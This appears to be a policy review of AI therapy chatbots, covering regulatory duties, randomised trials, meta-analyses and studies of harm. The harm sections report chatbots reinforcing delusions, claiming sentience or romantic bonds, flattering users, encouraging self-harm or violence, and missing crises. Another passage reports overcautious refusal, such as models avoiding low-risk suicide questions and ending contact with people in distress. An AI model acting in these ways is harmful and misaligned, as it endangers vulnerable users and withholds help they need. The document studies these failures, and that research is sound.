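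Recognising the limits of one's competence is partly a technical problem that newer models have not solved. ChatGPT's teenage version still missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the Youth AI Safety Institute thought it should have made. *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054* (Szoke, Pridgen and Held, 2025) proposes that developers specify which patients and settings they have tested a tool in, much as researchers do for a new psychotherapy. It also suggests having expert clinicians screen a random selection from several hundred sample conversations, and accepting a tool that does its intended job in at least 80% of them. That threshold might be good enough for a mood check-in, but it would be far too low for deciding who needs emergency care.

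The obstacles to a chatbot referring clients well are mostly financial rather than technical. A good therapist may call a colleague, check that there is an opening and stay in contact until the first appointment, while a chatbot usually gives a phone number. A company could pay clinicians to take urgent referrals, but this would be expensive, and an app that charges by the month loses money whenever it sends a user elsewhere. Human therapists have a similar conflict of interest, but they can lose their licence if they keep a client they cannot help.

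### When the service ends or the model changes

Therapists may stop seeing a client, but they should normally prepare the client for the ending and suggest other sources of help. Leaving someone in a crisis without care can be malpractice.

Chatbot companies have no general duty to arrange continued care for users when they end a service. Woebot's users lost access when the company closed the app. A company could give three months' notice, let users export their history and arrange for a human service to take those at high risk. A company that has run out of money can't arrange that transfer, so a regulator would need to require insurance or a reserve fund in advance.

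A company can also withdraw a model while keeping the app available. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which some users treated as a confidant, with GPT-5. After users protested, it restored the old model for paying customers within days. For someone who relied on GPT-4o, the change was a little like arriving for an appointment and finding that a stranger with their file had replaced their therapist. Szoke and colleagues add that it is hard to know when an update requires new safety checks. A move to a new generation of model probably does, but a small change in wording or response time might matter too.

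Sometimes a company ends a conversation because of what the user has said. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end chats automatically when a user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might pause the account if this kept happening. Constantin reported that OpenAI was also working on alerts to parents when it pauses a teenager's account. Ending the chat makes sense if the user wants help planning an attack. But a therapist who learns that a client is dangerous has a strong reason to stay in contact, and a ban without follow-up can leave the person just as dangerous and harder to observe. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT.

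### Records and supervision

A therapist's record contains a diagnosis, a treatment plan and an account of any risk, so that another clinician can take over. A chatbot can record every word of every session, but most general-purpose chatbots don't produce a clinical record like this unless the user asks for it. Software could write one for a clinician to check, but more can leak when records are more detailed and kept for longer.

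Outsiders also have difficulty getting these records from a company. British Columbia's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge killer's chats (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026). The company may have good legal reasons for both positions. But a licensing board can normally demand a therapist's records when it investigates a death, and no equivalent body has clear authority over a chatbot company.

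Supervision requires someone who can recognise bad therapy and is responsible for stopping it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects therapists who assign a chatbot to a patient to monitor it, perhaps by promptly reading entire chat logs when the risk is medium or high, and by regularly discussing the patient's experience when it is low. Its guidance also extends therapists' mandatory reporting duties to these chatbot conversations, but only to the extent that they monitor them. Therapists therefore take on more legal risk the more they read, which discourages monitoring. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuit could create the same bad incentive for companies.

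Software can do some of the checking, for example by flagging conversations in which a chatbot keeps agreeing with a delusion, but it can't be held accountable for the result. For chatbots sold directly to consumers, the simplest solution would be for the company to name a licensed clinical director who has the power to change or withdraw the product and whose licence would be at risk.

### Where each duty could fall

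| Duty | Where it falls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the service, its risks and the alternatives | Software | A chatbot can explain, answer questions and check understanding, if the company supplies honest information |
| Keeping a record of sessions | Software | Recording is automatic, though the company must control access |
| Recognising problems it cannot treat | Software, once it is reliable enough | Developers can test for this, but current systems still miss too many cases |
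| Finding the client other care | Responsible human or firm | Somebody has to agree to take the client |
| Continuing care after a closure or update | Responsible human or firm | It takes notice, money and a plan |
| Supervising treatment and answering for mistakes | Responsible human or firm | A board or court needs someone it can question and punish |
| Keeping conversations confidential | New law | HIPAA does not cover most consumer chatbots, and other privacy laws leave gaps |
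| Keeping conversations out of court | New law | The therapist's privilege depends on a licensed professional |
| Warning about threats and reporting child abuse | New law, then a responsible human or firm | Legislators need to set the threshold, and a person should review each case before anyone calls the police |

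## What trials show about benefit

In the best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, depressed adults improved more over eight weeks than similar adults on a waitlist. Later trials have mostly found smaller benefits, and some have found none, especially when the comparison group also got something to use. This evidence matters to all four answers because there is little reason to approve a treatment that doesn't work, and a ban does more harm if it removes an effective one.

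### The Therabot trial

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, used Meta advertisements to recruit 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waitlist. Participants reported their own symptoms, according to Psychiatric News (2025), although Dartmouth described them as diagnosed. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that the group at high risk of an eating disorder did not have an established one.

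The app prompted participants every day for four weeks to talk to Therabot, then let them keep using it without prompts for another four. The main depression measure was the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27. *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal from the National Elf Service, reports that average scores fell by 6.13 points in four weeks with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waitlist. By eight weeks, the drops had reached 7.93 and 4.22 points.

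Researchers usually express the difference between groups as an effect size, which divides that difference by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect on anxiety was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, and the effect on concerns about weight was 0.82 and 0.63. The published figures for depression are 0.85 to 0.90, although simply dividing the difference in average change by the spread of individual changes gives about 0.6.

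About 95% of people with access to Therabot tried it, and they sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on it. They rated their "therapeutic alliance", the trust and cooperation between client and therapist, at 3.59 on average, close to what outpatients report about human therapists. The outpatient ratings come from other studies because this trial did not include treatment by a human therapist.

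Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct bad replies, such as medical advice. That is about one safety intervention for every seven of the 106 users. At that rate, an app with 100,000 users would need about 14,000 safety interventions in two months. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with its supervisors. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

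Only seven people dropped out, very few for a study of an app. But all participants knew which group they were in and scored their own symptoms, and about 27% were already in some other treatment. Nearly 60% had a degree, and educated volunteers who answer an advertisement for an AI therapist may well like it more than most patients would.

### What the 51% figure leaves out

Dartmouth announced that Therabot users with depression had an average 51% reduction in symptoms. The reductions were 31% for anxiety and 19% for weight concerns. These figures measure change within the Therabot group, so they do not show how much of the change Therabot caused.

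Scores in the Therabot group fell by 7.93 points, or 51% of a starting score of about 15.5. Scores in the waitlist group, who never used the chatbot, fell by 4.22 points, more than half as much. If that group started at roughly the same level, its reduction was 27%. The effect of having Therabot is the difference between the groups, 3.71 points or about 24%.

People tend to volunteer for a depression study when they feel especially bad, and many of them would have felt somewhat better two months later anyway. Subtracting the waitlist group's change from the treatment group's change removes that part of the improvement.

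Factors other than the therapeutic technique can widen the gap between Therabot users and people on a waitlist. The users had daily prompts, something new to try and a reason to expect improvement. People on a waitlist know they have been given nothing, and some may put off looking for other help because they expect to get the treatment later.

An active comparison removes more of these influences, and *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference that can make. The researchers assigned 147 adults to three groups. One used ChatMind, a generative app that helps people define a problem and find a small step towards solving it, another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third got no treatment.

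The measured benefit of the ChatMind app depended heavily on what it was compared with. After three weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, had fallen 2.67 points further with ChatMind than with no treatment, but only 0.19 points further than with ChatGPT.

The trial was too small to rule out that ChatMind is moderately better or worse than ChatGPT. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety or well-being, and neither reached the 3.3-point benefit that Kuta and colleagues consider the smallest that matters clinically. Still, the result poses a problem for laws that regulate products by their intended purpose. Nevada's ban would cover ChatMind but probably not ChatGPT, and this trial provides no evidence that people are better off using ChatGPT.

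A waitlist is a fair comparison for people who would otherwise get no help. But there are fewer such people now that anyone can talk to a general-purpose chatbot for free, so a company selling a specialised chatbot should arguably have to show that its product works better than a free one.

### Trials since Therabot

The largest trial of a therapy chatbot since then tested Kai, which combines guided exercises with open conversation. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared Kai with face-to-face group therapy and a waitlist among 977 distressed Israeli students. An earlier paper by the same lead author reports almost identical results for 995 students, apparently from the same trial, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence.

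Kai did better than group therapy on anxiety, by about 2.1 points on a 21-point scale after 12 weeks. Anxiety fell by 0.9 points among Kai users but rose by 1.2 points in both the group therapy and waitlist groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from other students getting worse. The trial ran from April to October 2025, which included Israel's war with Iran. If Kai protected students from some of that stress, that would be a real benefit. The results are more impressive for students who began above the usual cut-off for anxiety. About 57% of them ended below it with Kai, against 10% in group therapy and 7% on the waitlist.

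But group therapy that does no better for anxiety than a waitlist is a weak benchmark. Group members attended 10 of the 12 sessions on average, and 91% called them helpful, even though their average anxiety rose. This supports the argument that clients cannot easily judge whether therapy is working, with a human therapist as much as with a chatbot. It is also a reason not to treat the high satisfaction scores for Kai and Therabot as strong evidence of benefit.

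Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as other students and improved more. Students who used Kai more also improved more overall, but the researchers did not assign how much each student used it, and some may have kept writing because they felt that Kai was helping.

Two other trials found essentially no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a year-long American trial of a generative maternal health chatbot, in which the comparison group got monthly children's books. The results make it unlikely that the chatbot improved average scores on either the depression or the anxiety scale by much more than one point. But the chatbot covered maternal health in general, and the trial enrolled people because they were pregnant or had a baby, not because they were distressed. The trial is therefore better evidence against offering chatbots widely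 than against using them as treatment.

The second null result comes from London, where *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* studied Wysa in patients waiting for National Health Service therapy. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial was small, and because Wysa grew out of scripted apps, the result may be weak evidence about fully generative systems. But these patients are the people the access argument is about, and only 99 of the 625 invited agreed to take part.

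The table compares these trials with Therabot's. The information on adverse events for Kai comes from ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), which covers the 995-student paper.

| Product and source | Sample | Comparison | Length | Result | Dropout and adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot (Heinz and colleagues) | 210 US adults | Waitlist | 4 weeks, then 4 without prompts | Better for depression, anxiety and weight concerns | 7 people left; staff stepped in 15 times over safety |
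| Kai (Shoshani and colleagues) | 977 Israeli students | Group therapy; waitlist | 12 weeks, with a check 3 months later | Better than both for anxiety; better than the waitlist for depression; no difference on trauma symptoms | 36% missed the final check; brief distress in 4 of 336 Kai users and 5 of 331 in group therapy |
| ChatMind (Kuta and colleagues) | 147 adults, mostly in North America | ChatGPT; no treatment | 3 weeks | Both chatbots better than nothing on one of two depression scales; no clear difference between them | 37% missed the final survey, though another count in the paper puts dropout at 52%; no adverse events |
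| Maternal health chatbot (Yesil) | 400 pregnant people and new parents from US minority groups | Monthly children's books | 12 months | No difference in depression or anxiety | More pregnancy complications in one analysis but not in another |
| Wysa (*Real-World Testing*) | 76 patients awaiting therapy in London | Waiting without Wysa | 12 weeks | No difference in depression or anxiety | 30 of 76 lost |

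Most of the remaining trials are smaller still. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) divided 60 Afghan women among ordinary GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to listen supportively, and a waitlist. Women whose style of language more closely matched the chatbot's tended to improve more. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral* (Yokotani and colleagues) found that a stand-alone chatbot reduced anxiety among students in Japan more than a waitlist did, and that the benefit was still there four weeks later. The study also included a pilot of the kind of combined care that Illinois forbids. Students who had a chatbot alongside group counselling saw larger falls in anxiety, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

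The participants in these trials are often students. *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 100 students in China, and *Harnessing large language models in virtual CBT for university students’ academic anxiety* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 60 to test a system that adds virtual reality. Students are easy to recruit, but they are also comfortable with chatbots, so their results may not carry over to a 55-year-old who has been depressed for a decade.

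None of these trials compared a chatbot with individual sessions from a licensed therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, has called its results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". He may be right, but he is comparing results from different studies with different patients, and only a direct trial could establish the claim.

### What the pooled results show

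The latest meta-analysis of generative chatbots, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, pools the results of 20 randomised trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports an effect size of 0.21 for depression, though a stricter calculation could not exclude zero. The effect size for anxiety was 0.14 and not statistically significant. If scores vary about as much as they did in the Therabot trial, 0.21 is a little over one point on the PHQ-9 depression scale.

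The underlying studies are weak. Fourteen of the 20 had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk. A few good trials could move the average in either direction, but for now it is a better guide than Therabot's results to what a typical generative chatbot does.

Other recent reviews give higher figures for depression, partly because they cover different products:

- *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, from May 2026, found an effect of 0.55 across 27 trials but rated the certainty of the evidence as low.
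- *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, from June, found 0.46 across 11 trials. The results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find a very large benefit or moderate harm.
- *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, from November, found 0.40 for depression across ten studies and almost nothing, 0.03, for anxiety across eight.

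The measured benefit also depends on the comparison group. In the May review, the effect on anxiety was 0.28 against passive controls and 0.18 against active ones. An October review of trials with university students, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, found an effect of 0.41 on depression when the comparison group got little or nothing. It found no reliable benefit when that group talked to another conversational program. Each student result rests on only two or three comparisons, so the pattern is more convincing than any single number.

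Scripted apps have been tested for longer, with similar results. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) compared two weeks of using Woebot, made by Darcy's company, with written information. Woebot helped with depression (an effect size of about 0.44) but not with anxiety. By 2024 Zhong and colleagues had pooled 18 chatbot trials, and *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* reports their effect sizes as 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports that the benefit had largely disappeared three months later. Generative chatbots are far better at conversation than scripted ones, but so far the pooled trials do not show that they treat depression better.

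### What these trials could not have found

Even if none of 336 Kai users had a serious adverse event, the true rate could be almost 1 in 100 by the rule of three. Many of the trials in the November meta-analysis also reported little about safety.

The trials also provide little evidence about severe illness or about children. The Kai trial excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders, and the ChatMind trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Therabot's depressed participants had scores of about 15, which usually indicates moderately severe depression, but their results can't be assumed to extend to psychosis or mania. The Therabot, Kai and ChatMind trials enrolled only adults, although many teenagers already use chatbots for support. The maternal health trial accepted participants from the age of 14, but their average age was nearly 33.

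The therapy trials lasted between three and 12 weeks, but people can use most of these products for as long as they want. Kai's advantage in reducing anxiety remained three months after treatment ended, which is encouraging, but by then more than a third of the students had stopped responding. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 adults for up to a year, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery.

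The gap in the trial evidence that matters most for the law is unsupervised use, because that is how most people use chatbots. In the Kai trial, licensed clinicians reviewed the warning signs that the software flagged, and in the Therabot trial, staff read the chatbot's replies. The trial of ChatMind and ChatGPT relied on automatic safeguards, so it came closest to ordinary use, but its participants were not seeking treatment and it lasted only three weeks.

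A trial's results may also no longer apply once the model is updated. The ChatGPT users in Kuta's trial mostly talked to GPT-4o between November 2024 and February 2025, and OpenAI had replaced it as the standard model months before the paper came out in April 2026. In a letter on this kind of research, Zhang calls the problem "model version drift". Today's models are far more capable and may therefore be better therapists, but they may also have new behaviors that no trial has measured.

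### Testing a treatment and testing a practitioner

When a psychologist treats depression with cognitive behavioural therapy, trials have already shown that the method helps on average, and the state has separately checked, through licensing, that the psychologist has the training to use it. Neither check replaces the other, because a therapist can apply a good method carelessly or carefully apply one that doesn't work.

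A therapy chatbot is both the method and the practitioner, and one test cannot be relied on to evaluate both. A chatbot could reduce depression on average and still mishandle the one user in 50 who becomes suicidal, or it could pass a test of clinical skill without making anyone better. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot showed a good deal of empathy but did not consistently adapt its techniques to the individual. Symptom scores alone would not have revealed that weakness, though they would be needed to tell whether the clients recovered.

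An examination and a supervised period are therefore not enough to license an AI system without evidence that clients improve. Bressman and colleagues' proposal partly allows for this by having the board review clinical results every year. But the board would also need a comparison group, because many of a chatbot's clients would have improved anyway, and looking only at them would repeat the mistake in the 51% figure.

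Device regulation fits the evidence best because it requires developers to show directly that a treatment works. By that standard, the evidence is thin. The FDA's advisers wanted trials to use a better comparison than a waitlist and to measure missed safety problems, and most trials so far would fall short on at least one of these. Approval based on a good trial would also cover only the people and uses tested, so a chatbot approved because it helped adults with moderate depression would not be approved to advise a 15-year-old with anorexia.

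The trials weaken the claim that only a human can relieve someone's symptoms, but they do not refute the case for human-only therapy, which rests largely on accountability. Qualified people monitored the two most favourable trials, so the results do not show that it is safe to remove the clinician. The results fit Vermont's and Rhode Island's laws, which let clinicians use such tools under supervision, better than they fit Illinois's.

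Supporters of disclosure and liability can point out that an adult who chooses a chatbot over nothing will probably gain a little, at least for a few weeks. A pooled benefit of about one point supports access less strongly than they usually claim, though it might still be worth having at a very low price. Honest disclosure would include that number. A company that advertised a 51% reduction in symptoms without mentioning the waitlist comparison would give an attorney general reasonable grounds to allege deception.

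## What studies show about harm

The trials of therapy chatbots were too small to reveal rare harms, so most researchers looking for those harms have a chatbot talk with simulated users and then grade its replies. A few instead read the chat logs of people who say a chatbot hurt them. Some chatbots still respond dangerously to people in crisis, though the best recent ones do so much less often. Nobody yet knows how many users chatbots harm, or whether they harm a larger share than human therapists do.

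### Stigma and unsafe replies

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and four of Meta's Llama models. In the first experiment, they described fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles, and asked the models questions such as whether they would work closely with the person described. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Neither showed any stigma towards people with ordinary troubles.

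These numbers are less alarming than they seem. The questions come from a survey of the American public, who showed about as much stigma as GPT-4o towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, and more towards depression. Questions about having someone as a neighbour or in-law also don't apply to a chatbot, so its answers may reveal little about how it would treat a client.

The second experiment tested chatbots with ten messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one, the user claims to be dead and wonders why everyone is acting normally. A suitable reply tells the user that they are probably alive. GPT-4o replied appropriately to about 45% of the messages about delusions and about 80% of those about suicide. Five commercial therapy bots replied appropriately to only around half of all the messages.

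Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. Few safety tests include a comparison with humans, but this one is small. Each therapist saw half of the messages, so the 93% is based on roughly 80 replies, about six of them unsuitable.

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025), 17 licensed therapists answered two scripted clients by text, then commented on how ChatGPT and the companion chatbots Replika and Pi had answered the same clients. On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made three suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. One therapist compared the chatbots' eagerness to give advice to an intern's.

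The second client became suicidal. Only three of the seven chatbots in the study gave a specific emergency number, and two of those gave it late. The therapists also complained that the chatbots had not asked whether the client had a plan or the means to carry it out. The therapists knew the replies came from chatbots, which may have made them harsher, but a supervisor would not accept such basic omissions from a trainee.

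Both studies describe old systems. Scholich's chatbots, which included GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, date from May 2024.

### Missed crises

In 2025 a team led by the research institute RAND published a test of chatbots using 30 questions about suicide, which 13 clinicians had rated for risk. The team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and coded all 9,000 replies, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*. One of the researchers said in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) that no chatbot had answered the very high-risk questions. But 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* reports that ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time to questions in the next-highest risk category. Gemini had the opposite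 problem and generally avoided even low-risk questions.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5 directly answered 34% of the high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 answered 79% and GPT-5.2 answered 56%. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3 answered none. An update can therefore make a model much worse on a test like this, and the next update may only partly reverse the decline.

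Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, whose therapy app, Ash, was also tested. Ash directly answered none of the high-risk questions and only about 5% of the very low-risk ones. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would score perfectly on the high-risk questions but would not help a mother trying to understand her son's illness.

Refusing can also be a failure. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes tests from 2025 in which few models kept the conversation open with a person in crisis. One open-source model became less likely to invite the user to keep talking as the signs of suicide risk increased.

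In the largest 2026 test, the research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better than older ones when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes responded poorly when the user wanted a story or role-play about suicide.

Products differ widely, though. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) simulated 960 conversations between chatbots and six suicidal characters, including a teenage girl and an elderly widow. Most of the team works for Singapore's media regulator. A language model flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, such as validating a harmful belief or encouraging a dangerous act. The table shows how often a chatbot received five or more flags in a 20-turn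 conversation.

| Chatbot, mid-2026 | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 87% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 93% |

The character presented as a therapist did worst. Even the two safest systems received at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations. Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe response. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and still did badly.

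The exact percentages call for some caution because the judge, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as one of the systems tested, and the six outside experts reviewed the definitions of harm but not the judge's verdicts. Only four of the six agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", one of the nine harmful behaviours. This is a problem for licensing because it suggests that even specialists disagree about when a chatbot has taken over a professional's job. But these problems don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 10% and 93%.

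*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) also reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to help. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reviews an earlier study in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps never directed suicidal users to emergency services.

### Reinforcing delusions

A delusion can grow over weeks of agreeable conversation with a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some believed they had discovered new physics, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

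In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance. It discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after only 56% of the 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them a third of the time.

These users volunteered, many through a support group, because something had gone wrong, so their logs cannot show how chatbots treat people in general. The logs are still valuable because they contain real conversations, some thousands of messages long, that researchers would struggle to invent.

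*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by the same lead author, used the logs to test newer models. Each model received 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 of these users and wrote its own next reply to each. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing an impossible belief or claiming to be conscious, in 86% of replies. GPT-5.4 did so in 16%, and one version of Grok 4.20 in about 70%.

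About half of the apparent drop from 86% to 16% probably reflects how the researchers chose the conversations. They picked ones where the original replies were bad, and when they ran GPT-4o again on the same material, its rate was only 50%. The remaining drop, from 50% to 16%, is still large.

Progress was also uneven. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence far more often than older GPT models, but still did so in only 63% of the replies where it should have. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic feelings or a close bond about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

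Longer conversations made several problems worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30% to 41%. A safety test that stops after 20 turns may therefore underestimate how often a chatbot responds poorly to someone who has talked to it every night for a month.

### Emotional dependence

In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the best-known controlled study of heavy use. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. People who used ChatGPT more also tended to be lonelier, but this is weaker evidence of harm because the researchers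 did not assign how much people used it.

Short experiments suggest that chatbots can help with loneliness. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person. But a chatbot that eases loneliness in the short term could still replace friendships over a year. To test this, a study would have to randomly limit some people's use for many months, and few heavy users would volunteer for that.

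In the chat logs, conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also ran longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. These patterns might help explain how dependence develops, but they are again only correlations. A developer could test whether such messages prolong conversations by training a chatbot not to flirt or claim feelings and seeing whether people leave sooner.

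*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes harms, such as lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, that can build up even when no single reply is unsafe. Tests that grade replies individually would not detect these harms.

### Delay in seeking care

Delayed treatment may be the most important harm for the debate over licensing, and it has the least evidence. Someone with worsening bipolar disorder might spend six months discussing their moods with a chatbot that never says anything dangerous, when they needed medication in the first week.

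*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes one woman who hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist but confided them to a chatbot. Most young people who use chatbots for mental health advice have not discussed that use with anyone. Neither fact shows that people would have sought help sooner without a chatbot, and some might never have put their feelings into words.

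Chatbots can also bring people into care. In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, referrals rose by 15% at talking-therapy services in England that adopted a self-referral chatbot from Limbic, the company now in the FDA's pilot, compared with 6% at similar services that did not. That chatbot was designed to collect information for a human service, and a company that earns money from app subscriptions has less reason to refer its users to one.

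Trials so far have mostly measured symptoms rather than whether using a chatbot delays people from seeing a professional. Researchers could study this delay fairly cheaply by randomly offering a chatbot to people with new symptoms and recording when they first see a professional.

### Why the big numbers are not harm rates

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represented about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) cites the first figure as a reason to test chatbots urgently.

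It is a good reason, but the figure includes all users in trouble, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. According to federal surveys, about 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, and more than 1% make a plan. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will include many such people. People also seek out chatbots because they are distressed, as sick people go to hospitals.

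Counts of cases may also understate or overstate harm. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals. The true number could be far higher, since most people have never heard of the project. But some of the people in those cases would probably have become delusional without a chatbot.

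A rough calculation shows how large an effect such counts could miss. More than 48,000 Americans died by suicide in 2024. Pew found in 2026 that 24% of Americans used chatbots daily. If the same share applied to people who die by suicide, about 11,500 daily users would die that way each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised or lowered daily users' risk by 1%, the difference would be about 115 deaths a year, which no one could detect with current data.

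Simulated tests do not show how often real conversations go wrong either, because researchers write the users' messages to provoke failures. Real users may also be vaguer than simulated ones, or talk for much longer. A review of 119 papers found that it remains unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur in practice or how they affect users, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026).

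Harm from general-purpose chatbots is not systematically reported. Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries their products may have caused, but makers of these chatbots have no such duty. Moore, Anthis and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities. They also mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have made them worse. Health services could run similar reviews without companies' permission.

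### Compared with what?

Human therapists also harm some clients. Estimates of how many clients get worse during treatment usually fall between 5% and 10%. In a survey published in 2016, about 5% of more than 14,000 people who had received psychological treatment in England and Wales reported lasting bad effects.

Clients who get worse during therapy might have got worse without it. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues compared people who received therapy for depression with control groups. Typically, 4% of clients deteriorated with therapy, compared with 11% of people in the control groups. Therapy therefore seems to prevent more deterioration than it causes, at least in trials, where therapists tend to be well trained and closely supervised.

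Some licensed therapists also harm clients in ways that a chatbot cannot. In US surveys, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, around 4% of therapists admitted to having had sex with a client. Later surveys found lower rates, though therapists who have done this have an obvious reason not to answer. The surveys show that a licence does not guarantee safety, but the 4% figure cannot be compared with the percentage of chatbot conversations that go wrong, because it is a share of therapists, not of clients.

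A 2013 meta-analysis by Harvey Whiteford and colleagues estimated that 23% of untreated adults with depression recover within three months and 53% within a year. A chatbot would therefore appear to cure about half of its depressed users in a year even if it did nothing to treat their depression.

A chatbot should be compared with what the user would otherwise do. For someone who would see a good therapist, the share of chatbot users who get worse has to be below 4%, and for someone who would get no help, below 11%. No one has a comparable figure for chatbots, because their trials usually report average scores and not how many people got worse. The Kai trial came closest, but its nine cases of brief distress are too few to support a conclusion. Researchers could probably calculate deterioration rates from the data they already have, and regulators could reasonably require them to do so.

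### What an entry test could catch

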